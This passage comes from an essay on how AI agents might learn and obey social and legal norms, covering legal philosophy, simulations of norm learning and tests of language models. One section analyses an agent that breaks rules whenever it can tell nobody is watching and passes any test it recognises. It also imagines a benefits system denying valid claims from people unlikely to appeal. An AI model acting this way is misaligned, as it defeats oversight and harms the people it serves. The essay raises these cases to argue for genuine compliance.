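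Hart's account ties rules closely to what a group does. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* describes critics' objection to this, which is that people's duties can go further than their practices, as with obligations to future generations. An agent that learned its duties only from what people do and criticise would miss any duty that its community had so far neglected.

### Which rules count, and where they run out

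Conduct alone does not show which rules are law. Shapiro's example is jaywalking, which may be illegal in a city where everyone does it. In Hart's account, officials share a rule of recognition, which sets the tests other rules must pass to count as law. In England, one such test is whether the Queen in Parliament enacted the rule. Kramer's *In Defense of Hart* describes the rule of recognition as the means by which officials identify their legal system's norms. It exists because officials accept and use it, and no further law makes it valid. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019), illustrate this with the United States Constitution, which is a source of law for Americans because they treat it as one.

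Hart admitted that a legal system could exist even in the extreme case where only its officials accepted the rule of recognition. He thought such a society would be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse. Hadfield and Weingast ask more of ordinary people, because in their model nobody else can penalise the seller.

An artificial agent can use the rule of recognition to tell which of the demands people make of it are legally binding. The purchasing agent may receive a court order to pay one supplier and a letter from an elected official urging it to drop another. If it ranked the two by how much harm the sender could do to the retailer, it might well put the letter first. An agent that had learned how officials in its jurisdiction identify law would know that only the court order creates a legal duty.

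Once the agent has found the right rule, it may still be unclear whether the rule covers the case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of a car's features, and the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether the rule covers them. Hart calls this the open texture of general rules. Rules for interpreting the word would not remove the problem, because they too would use general words that need interpreting. Rules can therefore only partly meet Fuller's demand that they be clear.

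Hart gives a deeper reason than the vagueness of language. He says we have to make fresh choices "because we are men, not gods". Lawmakers don't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, so they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. When they banned cars, buses and motorcycles, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they didn't decide whether quiet also matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Someone has to decide that when the case comes up.

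A legislature could avoid the choice by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, for example as anything with wheels and a motor. It would then ban the toy car, and perhaps a motorised wheelchair, without having thought about either. Legal systems more often compromise by making firm rules about acts such as killing, where few circumstances change people's view, and setting looser standards elsewhere. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave an agency to decide what that means after hearing arguments. The law of negligence requires "due care" and lets courts decide afterwards whether a person took enough.

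A powerful AI system might reduce lawmakers' ignorance of facts by listing thousands of cases they had overlooked. But it could not look up their decision about the toy car, because they never made one. On Hart's account, an agent can apply the rule to an ordinary car without consulting anyone. With the toy car, it has to find out who has authority to choose, or predict that person's choice and be ready to act differently if the prediction is wrong.

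### Raz and Dworkin on what a rule does to reasoning

Hart explains what it is to accept a rule but says little about why anyone should. His student Joseph Raz gave an answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose two people disagree about a debt and ask an arbitrator to settle it. She considers the contract, the deliveries and the payments, and decides. If each person then acts on his own reading of the same evidence, there was no point in asking her. Her decision is supposed to replace those considerations in their reasoning. Raz calls a reason of this kind pre-emptive. It replaces only the considerations that the authority was meant to weigh, so other reasons, such as an emergency outside the dispute, may still count.

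Raz thinks an authority normally has a claim to obedience when people would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A patient may do better by following a doctor's prescription than by choosing her own dose. In other cases, people need a shared decision more than an expert one.

For the purchasing agent, therefore, the court's order settles whether the retailer owes the money. The agent should not weigh the order against the price of the goods, the chance of enforcement and its own view of the contract. A bad man does weigh them, since to him the order only changes the expected cost of not paying. Raz's test also creates a difficulty for very capable machines, because an agent that judged contracts better than the court would lose one reason to defer to it. It would still have reason to defer if the supplier, the retailer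 and other traders needed one answer they could all rely on.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin objected to the idea that judges simply choose when the rules don't settle a case. He argued that they should decide by the principles that best fit and justify the community's past legal practice. Suppose earlier rulings admitted prams and a noisy lawnmower to Hart's park but excluded a fast, silent scooter. A wish for quiet doesn't explain admitting the lawnmower or excluding the scooter, but concern for pedestrians' safety could explain all three rulings. On that principle, a slow toy car may be allowed in. If two principles fit the rulings about equally well, the judge must ask which of them better justifies the practice morally.

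Reasoning like Dworkin's judge requires more of an artificial agent than prediction does. The judge works out what the court ought to decide given its history, so she can conclude that the court was wrong. A good forecast of the court's decisions, by contrast, includes any mistake the court usually makes. To reason as the judge does, an agent would need moral judgment of its own, and its developers would have to say where that judgment comes from.

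Raz's and Dworkin's theories also suggest different designs for the agent. Raz holds that people must be able to tell what an authority has directed without reopening the questions its directive was meant to settle, while Dworkin's method often requires moral argument to establish what the law is. In routine purchasing, Raz's approach seems safer, because an auditor can much more easily check whether the agent followed a published order than whether it found the best justification of a body of cases. But Raz's approach gives the agent little guidance where no authority has issued a directive.

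### Smith's impartial spectator

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell take their model of a good agent from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith describes people judging their own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed onlooker, whom he calls the impartial spectator, would see it. People learn to imagine this spectator by living among others, watching them praise and blame, and realising that others judge them in the same way. Smith was arguing against philosophers who thought that reason discovers moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones.

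Smith distinguishes being blamed from deserving blame. A person who cheats in secret may escape all criticism, but he has still done something that is "the natural and proper object of blame". Innocent people can also be blamed. Smith discusses Jean Calas, who was executed in 1762 after a court in Toulouse wrongly convicted him of murdering his son. A person who cared only about actual blame would want to avoid Calas's fate and would envy the undetected cheat, whereas Smith's moral person dreads being in the cheat's position.

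The bad man has no use for the distinction between predicting punishment and accepting a rule. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell need it to ask for compliance as well as competence. They propose to measure compliance by counting all of an agent's violations, including those no one would punish.

But they adopt only part of Smith's idea. Their measure records conduct, so an agent that never considers cheating gets the same score as one that considers it each time and decides against it. The measure also uses the community's own classifications as the standard. Smith's spectator can sometimes side with a person against everyone around him, as it would have with Calas, but an agent that acted on such a disagreement would score worse.

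### The agent that is never caught

An agent could predict sanctions perfectly and break a rule whenever it would gain and nobody would find out. Such an agent knows how any court would classify its acts, and nobody ever punishes it. But it lacks what Hart calls the internal point of view, because it treats the rule as information about other people. It also treats every authoritative decision as one more consideration to weigh against its gains, which is incompatible with accepting authority on Raz's account.

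A defender of the predictive approach can reply that social order needs only reliable conduct. If honest deliveries arrive every time, the buyer has no reason to care why the seller is honest. Hadfield and Weingast criticise theories that explain legal order by people's taste for fairness or voluntary compliance, because such theories don't explain where the taste comes from, and their own model doesn't assume it. Even Hart requires acceptance only from officials. On this view, the remedy for misconduct is to change the chance of getting caught, and nobody has to investigate a machine's attitudes.

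The reply is right that order does not depend on a particular inner experience. But in Hadfield and Weingast's model, a cheated buyer always notices, because she receives something worthless. A regulator may never discover that a report is false, and an agent that responds only to sanctions is no more reliable than the monitoring it is under.

An agent that predicts punishment perfectly can break a rule more often than one that cannot. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to gain 1 by breaking a rule, inspectors watch 20 of them, and the penalty for a detected violation is 10. A person who knows only that inspectors watch one case in five expects an average penalty of 2 for each gain of 1, so he obeys all 100 times. An agent that can tell which cases the inspectors are watching breaks the rule in the other 80, and even a penalty of 1,000 would not deter it, because it is never caught. Inspections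 it could not foresee would restore the deterrent. The argument against the predictive agent is therefore strongest for systems that can recognise when someone is checking on them. Such an agent would also pass any test it recognised, so its developers could learn little from its good record about what it does elsewhere.

The same agent would be a poor enforcer. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyer A joins a boycott on B's behalf only because the others would notice if she kept buying. A market of agents like her would have more hidden violations and fewer people willing to make sacrifices to punish the visible ones.

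These arguments support asking for compliance, but they don't show that the agent must accept rules from any particular motive. Developers need some reason to expect the same conduct in situations they have never observed, and a record of avoiding penalties does not provide one. They would have one if they could establish that the agent had a stable disposition to follow the rule.

Hart's point about judges raises a further difficulty when an AI system makes official decisions, such as whether to grant claims for public benefits. Other people then try to predict the system's decisions, and they can use the rules to do so only if someone applies those rules. If the system aimed only to avoid being overruled, it could refuse valid claims from everyone it expected not to appeal.

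## How an agent can infer norms from behaviour and sanctions

An agent has to find out what a community's rules are, whether it accepts them or only wants to avoid punishment. A newcomer to a village might notice that everyone walks around a certain meadow, hear a farmer scold a boy for crossing it, or find a notice on the gate. Computer scientists have built artificial agents that learn from each of these kinds of evidence, so far mostly in small simulated worlds.

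### Beliefs about rules and about reactions

In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe a group's norms with two functions. A classification scheme, C, labels each action in each situation as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each response a member might make to a violation she sees. In the village, C might label crossing the meadow impermissible until the farmers have cut the hay. Under σ, a neighbour who sees someone cross before then might scold him three times in ten and otherwise do nothing.

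The newcomer knows neither C nor σ, so she assigns a probability to each combination of the two functions and revises these probabilities as she watches and acts. She has to infer both, because knowing only C would not let her tell an enforced rule from one that everybody ignores, and knowing only how readily her neighbours scold people would not tell her what they scold people for. Each of her own actions brings a material payoff, minus any sanctions she can expect, and may also teach her something about the rules that she can use later.

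Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use this framework to quantify competence and compliance. They consider a range of communities that an agent might enter, with a probability for each. The agent is ε-competent if the value it achieves across that range is within ε of what an agent that already knew the norms would achieve. Here ε is an amount of value, whereas in the boycott model it was a probability. The measure depends on the range, so an agent could be highly competent across American offices but incompetent in a monastery.

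They measure compliance by sanction regret, the number of impermissible acts, punished or not, that an agent commits beyond those it would commit if it followed the group's equilibrium, with later acts counting for less. The agent that broke a rule in the 80 cases inspectors weren't watching would be at least as competent as any agent that obeyed the rule, but its sanction regret would be 80 before discounting later acts.

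Sanction regret is easy to compute in a simulation, where the programmer wrote C and can log every act. Outside a simulation, someone would have to detect unpunished violations, which people often hide.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn norms without seeing any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own desires but nearly always follow a shared set of rules. It works out what the others would do without rules, and when they repeatedly pass up something they would want, it treats this as evidence of a rule. The agent starts with a probability for each possible rule and revises it by Bayes' theorem, according to how well the rule predicts what the others do.

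Suppose the newcomer gives a probability of 0.1 to a rule against crossing the meadow. The meadow lies on the shortest way to the well, and she estimates that a villager who was free to cross it would do so half the time. She then sees ten villagers go around. If there is a rule and everyone keeps it, this was certain to happen. If there is no rule, the chance of it was 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Bayes' theorem gives

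P(rule | ten detours) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.99.

The result depends on her estimate of what people want. If the meadow were so muddy that an unconstrained villager would cross only one time in twenty, ten detours would raise the probability only to about 0.16. The calculation also treats the villagers' choices as independent. If nine of them were following the first, she effectively has one observation, and the probability should be about 0.18.

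She should also allow for some disobedience. If she assumes that everyone keeps the rule, she has to conclude that there is no rule as soon as one villager crosses. If she expects people to break it one time in ten, the probability that the rule exists is still about 0.82 after nine detours and one crossing.

A harder problem is that people may avoid the meadow for another reason, such as snakes. If she initially gave the two alternative explanations, snakes and a rule, a probability of 0.1 each, ten detours would raise each to about 0.5, and a thousand more would not make either more likely than the other. To tell them apart, she would need to see how the villagers react when somebody crosses.

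Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow five rules. These are a mix of prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty. A newcomer watches the agents, considers 68 possible rules, and accepts any rule whose probability reaches 0.95.

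After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83 percent of the real rules on average. But only about a third of the rules it accepted were real, so it typically ended up with around thirteen rules in a group that had five. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. Their newcomer had a considerable advantage, though, because it began with a good model of its world and a list of candidate rules that included the real ones.

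Some of these errors came from situations that never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move about while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and concluded that a rule forbade this. The newcomer also doubted a real rule, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. This duty was hard to fulfil because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. An agent that only follows the rules it infers mostly wastes effort on an imaginary prohibition, but one that also enforces them would punish others for doing nothing wrong.

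In a further experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. Novices learned a prohibition on eating too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. The prohibition applied to everyone, so novices could learn it from any agent, whereas a new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one older cleaner. The agents also chose again every ten steps which of the likely rules to follow. They often abandoned a duty halfway through as a result, which left novices even less to observe.

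Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out sanctions partly because designers can often build the motivation to comply into a machine, and every agent in their simulation had it. An agent that learned only from conduct might conclude that a rule did not exist if people often broke it, even if each violation drew a rebuke.

### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used public sanctions as evidence of a group's norms. Their agents learn by reinforcement, which means each tries out actions and gradually repeats those that bring it reward. The agents learn separately, but all of them can see every sanction. Each has a classifier that learns from these sanctions to label conduct as approved or disapproved. The designers also gave each agent a motive to punish in line with the group, so what the classifier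 learns affects which actions the agent finds rewarding.

Suppose a few villagers happen to scold people who cross the meadow. The other villagers' classifiers begin to label crossing as disapproved, so those villagers start scolding too, and each new scolding gives everyone's classifier another example. Soon villagers lose more from being scolded than they gain by crossing. *Normative Modules* describes this as a bandwagon effect that stabilises norms. Vinitsky and colleagues showed that norms do emerge among such agents, but the same effect can presumably establish a wasteful rule as well as a useful one, so they also studied the conditions under which the norms benefit the group.

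This approach could suit trading agents that belong to rival firms, which might refuse to share their agents' rewards or code but agree to publish penalties. It works less well where sanctions are private, as *Normative Modules* points out, because the classifier has few examples. A customer who stops buying from a shop without saying why has sanctioned it, but other customers may not notice, and the shop may not know what it did wrong.

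Sanctions also become rare when a norm works well. Once everyone stays off the meadow, nobody scolds anyone, and the newcomer can learn only from their detours. Rare sanctions also make it hard to establish that something is allowed. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule against crossing exists, and that if it does, one violation in twenty will draw a visible rebuke. She would have to see 58 people cross without a rebuke before her probability that the rule exists fell below 0.05.

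An agent that learns from sanctions may also learn to break norms without being caught. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training AI systems on scored behaviour favours such agents, because developers weed out only the cheats they catch. The paper recommends designing systems so that clearly forbidden options are unavailable, and relying on trained dispositions and oversight in cases where it is unclear how a rule applies. A designer could block payments to an agent's own account in this way, but she could not block violations of local norms she has never heard of, which are the norms an agent has to infer.

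### What silly rules teach a newcomer

A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, take an example from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would break the same rules as this man.

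Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that rules such as dress codes and food taboos help people judge how well a group enforces its norms. A woman deciding whether to stay in a group needs to know how many members would stand up for her if someone wronged her. She could wait until someone does, but she might then be harmed and have no one defend her. If the group also has dress codes and food taboos, she can see much sooner who enforces rules.

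In their model, agents meet in pairs, with one randomly assigned to be the potential victim of a violation and the other a bystander. Some agents are punishers, and a potential offender obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the offender obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it, while a silly rule doesn't affect her payoff either way. Before costs, belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile if more than half its members are punishers. Silly rules add encounters without changing the number that involve important rules.

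Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which 60 percent of members were punishers. In one set of simulations, members started with a correct estimate of this share but had little confidence in it, as if they had seen only two encounters. Meeting one non-punisher lowers such a member's estimate to 40 percent, so a little bad luck can make her leave a group worth staying in. An estimate based on 50 encounters would fall only to 59 percent. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. When silly rules were less common, even the groups that survived lost most of their members.

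In another set of simulations, only 40 percent of members were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a benefit too, since members found out sooner that the group no longer protected them.

Silly rules help only if signalling takes little from a punisher's payoff. In each encounter, a punisher loses a small amount by signalling that she is one. When 60 percent of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average under an important rule. A member is the victim half the time, so each important encounter is worth 0.1 to her. If nine silly encounters accompany each important one, a punisher signals ten times. At a loss of 0.0005 per signal, she loses 0.005 in total, which is little for the information. At 0.02 per signal, she loses 0.2, twice what the important encounter is worth. When Hadfield-Menell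 and colleagues set the loss at 0.02 and gave members a confident estimate from the start, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

Silly rules can also give agents practice in enforcement. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, groups of eight simulated agents learn to gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry gets only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. By then, it has eaten many other berries and can hardly tell which one did the harm. People face similar puzzles. Some Latin American groups traditionally add ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill, but the cooks generally cannot explain why they add it.

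A taboo can save agents from having to work out for themselves which colour is poisonous. In one version of the simulation, an agent that eats the poisonous colour acquires a mark that only the others can see. Any agent can fire a beam that takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target has a mark, the shooter receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Another version adds a taboo on one harmless colour, with the same mark and the same rewards.

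The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. They first learned to shoot marked agents and then to avoid the forbidden berries, because breaking the taboo went unpunished until others could enforce it. A second taboo gave them more practice early on. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into shooting innocent agents, but no group with two did.

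The silly taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training. Every correct punishment lowers the group's score by 20 points, about as much as a poisoned agent loses on seven berries, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry protects nobody directly. The taboo's benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify or more agents shared the space, though the pattern was uneven. Because the environment marks offenders and rewards those who punish them, the experiment does not show that agents could work out a classification for themselves.

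Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish silly rules from important ones. Such a system would expect dress codes to vary more between towns than rules against speeding do, and it would give up the silly rules first when it could not keep them all. The maize example suggests some caution, because adding ash looks like a silly rule to a cook who doesn't know about niacin.

### Learning which authority a group follows

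Many groups have a court, a chief or a written code that states their rules. *Altared Environments* adds such a source of rules to a simulated farm, where sixteen agents plant and eat berries. Half prefer red berries and half prefer green. All berries ripen faster when most of the crop is one colour, but planting earns nothing, so agents are tempted to eat what others have planted. An altar in the middle of the map displays red, the colour everyone should plant. An agent that steps on the altar stores the altar's image in memory. Agents can also zap each other, which always takes 10 points from the target. The agent that zaps gains 10 points if the target's latest planting was not red or the target has stopped planting, and loses 10 if the target was complying.

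The experiment compared this farm with one that had the same rewards but no altar, and with one where agents could zap each other without penalty or reward. Agents on the farm without penalties or rewards for zapping never settled on a colour. On the other two farms, more than 95 percent of the crop became one colour, but agents with an altar earned more throughout training, excluding what they gained or lost by punishing. Fewer of them planted the wrong colour or stopped planting. They also learned to punish offenders increasingly often, while agents without an altar largely stopped punishing anyone.

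The result in *Altared Environments* is weak evidence that the agents learned to consult an authority. The altar displayed red throughout, so an agent could do just as well by learning to zap anyone who wasn't red. A better test would change the altar's colour and see whether the agents followed it. The paper leaves changing altars, and altars that contradict each other, to future work.

In *Normative Modules*, a newcomer to the village of Skymeadow has to find out which authority, if any, the villagers follow. One or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The newcomer is told on arrival to be a good citizen, and the language model GPT-4 proposes what it does and says. The newcomer also has a normative module, a separate component that infers the local norm and adjusts the newcomer's conduct to it. The module prompts the model to predict whether the villagers would criticise each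 proposed action and whether each chieftain would. It then uses the standard weighted majority algorithm to give more weight to the chieftains whose views match the villagers' criticism.

In a common form of the algorithm, each source starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight with every wrong prediction. After three errors, a chieftain's weight is 1/8, so a rival who was right each time has eight times as much influence. Once an agent has identified the authority, it can learn a new rule from the authority's announcement, before anyone has broken the rule.

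One experiment had a single chieftain, who recommended apples. The villagers ignored her, picked other fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one villager, the agent with the module still picked apples some of the time, but with five it almost entirely stopped. A GPT-4 agent without the module went on picking many apples despite the criticism. In the other experiment, several chieftains made announcements and the villagers all followed one of them. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit.

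The villagers followed fixed scripts and voiced their criticism openly, and the experimenters ran each setting only three times. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about whether current models need a separate module. Wynn and colleagues observed failures in agents that had only a memory of earlier rounds, which suggests that some current models still need help.

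### Overlapping groups, changing norms and costly lessons

In all these experiments, the experienced agents share a single classification scheme. But people belong to households, workplaces, religious groups and online communities at the same time, and each group may classify conduct differently. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add that the institutions of a larger group often decide which matters a smaller group may settle for itself. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not violate federal anti-discrimination law.

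An agent that pools evidence from several groups can miss a norm that one group follows strictly. Suppose the newcomer sees ten members of one family go around the meadow, while five of ten other villagers cross it. If she starts with a probability of 0.1 that there is a rule, expects one violation in ten and treats all twenty people as one group, her estimate rises to about 0.19. Considering the family separately would raise it to about 0.98, but she would need to know who belongs to which group, and she would have fewer observations of each.

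A long record of compliance makes an agent slow to notice that a rule has lapsed. If the newcomer has seen 100 detours and the village then drops the rule, she will need about 110 more observations before she thinks there is an even chance that the rule is gone. The weighted majority algorithm can also be slow to adapt. If a chieftain makes twenty wrong predictions and then wins the villagers' respect, her rival must also make twenty wrong predictions before their weights are equal. An agent can adapt faster by giving less weight to old evidence, but it then becomes less sure of stable rules that seldom come up.

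Sometimes an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, perhaps because nobody else is in its position. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that this sets a lower limit on ε. Suppose the newcomer's house is the only one with a gate into a neighbour's orchard, and using it as a short cut is worth 1 a day to her. Half of all villages would allow this, and the other half would impose a penalty of 3 each time. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 every day from today is worth 10. A newcomer who knew the norms would use the gate only where the village allowed it, for an average of 5. One who didn't know them would do best to try the gate once and stop if she was penalised. She would get 10 in a tolerant village and −2 in a strict one, an average of 4. This is 1 less than the informed newcomer gets, so ε cannot be less than 1. If she never tried the gate, she would have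 no sanction regret but would fall short by 5.

Experience in other communities can give an agent better initial guesses about which acts a new group is likely to punish. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suspect that human norm systems share enough structure for agents to become highly competent this way. But when a single violation could do serious harm, as with a false report to a regulator, an agent should not experiment at all.

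The newcomer could also ask before she opens the gate. If asking meant a loss of 0.2, her shortfall would drop from 1 to 0.2, and she would break no rule. She would still need to know whose answer the village treats as authoritative. If she asked someone whose views the other villagers ignored, she might get permission and still face the penalty.

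## Tests of language models on unfamiliar norms

Language models are trained on text that describes a vast number of human customs, so a model may already have learned a common norm, such as shutting a gate behind you in a village. This training helps much less with a rule that one village adopted last month and nobody has written about. A model can therefore be good at recalling familiar norms without being able to learn new ones.

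### Familiar norms

Most tests have measured recall. The Social Chemistry dataset pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb that people wrote for them, and NormBank sorts norms by social and cultural setting. A model could have learned such knowledge in training, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NormGym*.

Language models do very well on written questions about the norms of one country. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as crying on a bus. Americans had rated how appropriate each was on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were, and GPT-5 did better than 97.8 percent of the participants.

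The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while people gave their own. A participant who personally minds people reading in church may give a rating far from the average and still know what the norm is. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly reflect what people think the shared norm is. The models also made some odd mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's prediction of 2.73 for reading in church, which Americans rated 6.43.

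Models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their correlation with the ratings averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation.

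The models estimated norms about kissing and flirting better than norms about talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about norms of decency. None of them recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Prompts in the local language helped a little. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to express it. In either case, an agent that relied on its unaided estimates abroad would expect too few differences in norms.

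An agent may also know a norm but not apply it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary tasks in 550 simulated scenes, shown in the first person. Each task could be done with or without breaking a norm that the instructions did not mention. For example, a model could reach a building across the road with or without using the crosswalk. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent.

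Compliance rose when the instructions mentioned a broad category such as traffic rules, and rose further when they stated the rule. Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help: a description of the relevant objects in the scene, a hint that a separate model generated from the image and the task, and a list of general norms from NormBank. The description and the hint each improved compliance more than the list did. The model had apparently learned enough norms but often failed to recognize that one applied.

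The results of an older test, *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), fit this explanation. Models watched short first-person videos and chose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. The top-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70 percent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to misperceiving the scene. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

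### A rule that the newcomer has to discover

Wynn and colleagues invented rules so that recall would help little. In their experiment, a newcomer joins two established agents to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the established agents run on GPT-5 nano. The established agents follow one of 48 rules, such as including a musical note, writing fewer than 30 words, or replacing "therefore" with the made-up word "plok". If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the established agents share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go by.

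A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions got fewer than 30 percent of the questions right. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, mostly failed to follow the rules with memory alone.

Wynn and colleagues then added normative modules, which use a language model to rewrite the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit gives the model transcripts of past discussions and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
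- Infer + Edit first writes a short description of the rule and then applies it.
- The Contrastive module compares messages that follow the rule with newcomer messages that met a refusal.
- The Theory of Mind module keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the rule to be and what each established member seems to believe.

The modules generally helped, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit, the simplest, did best, following the rule about 61 percent of the time. Infer + Edit ranged from 6 percent on Qwen3 8B to 63 percent on Gemma 4 31B. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added almost nothing. When the Theory of Mind module also estimated what the members thought of the newcomer, its average on six rules rose from 20.0 to 21.1 percent.

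Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit architecture for learning norms, but differences in their prompts could explain the results more simply. They never told the memory-only newcomer that there was a rule, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. In the prompts for three of the modules, they stated that the group follows a hidden rule, and in two of these they also suggested looking for required words or symbols. The experiment thus changed both the architecture and the amount of information. A fairer comparison would give the memory-only newcomer the same hints. Its failure without them still matters, because people joining a group seldom get such hints either, and noticing that there is a rule is arguably part of normative competence.

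Some failures also had little to do with learning. The modules followed rules that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 percent of the time, but rules that required a word to appear an exact number of times only 17 percent of the time. A model could learn that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Other results are harder to explain. When a rule required messages to open with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62 percent of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6 percent for "zorbax". Newcomers satisfied the rule to write at least three paragraphs more often than any other, but they may sometimes have done so without learning anything.

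### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In real groups, people do many things that no norm requires. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual members personal habits. For example, the rule could be to include a smiley face, while one member happens to write everything in lower case. A newcomer that understood the refusals would adopt the smiley face and ignore the personal habits.

The newcomers copied both the rule and the habits, and modules that followed the rule better also copied more habits. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the rule, which was to include a lightning bolt, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements. The modules designed to attend to refusals copied somewhat less than the others.

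This is hardly a mistake for Direct Edit, which is instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts. It is more clearly a mistake for the Theory of Mind module, which is instructed to look for what appears in every established member's messages. A habit of only one member doesn't meet that requirement.

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, and Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that they do this because they see the actions as norms. But children copy selectively. In a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, also cited in the paper, preschoolers considered material costs when deciding whether to copy a pointless action.

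To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its module both had information about the limit. A selective newcomer would have skipped the sonnet and kept to the rule, but accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, both fell by more than half.

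Wynn and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models kept copying indiscriminately. That is plausible, but the sonnets and lists also added new material to the transcripts, which may have made a short rule harder to find. The comparison with children is also loose, because no people took part in the debate experiment and a preschooler copying an adult's actions faces a very different task from a program editing text.

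### Learning the rules of a simulated café

Li and colleagues put the newcomer into a simulated café where it has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine other agents move around the same grid. They are subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms, which concern where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue, or how they share seats and doors. One norm forbids moving on two consecutive turns. Another requires agents in orange shirts to leave through the left door, those in green through the bottom door and those in blue through the right.

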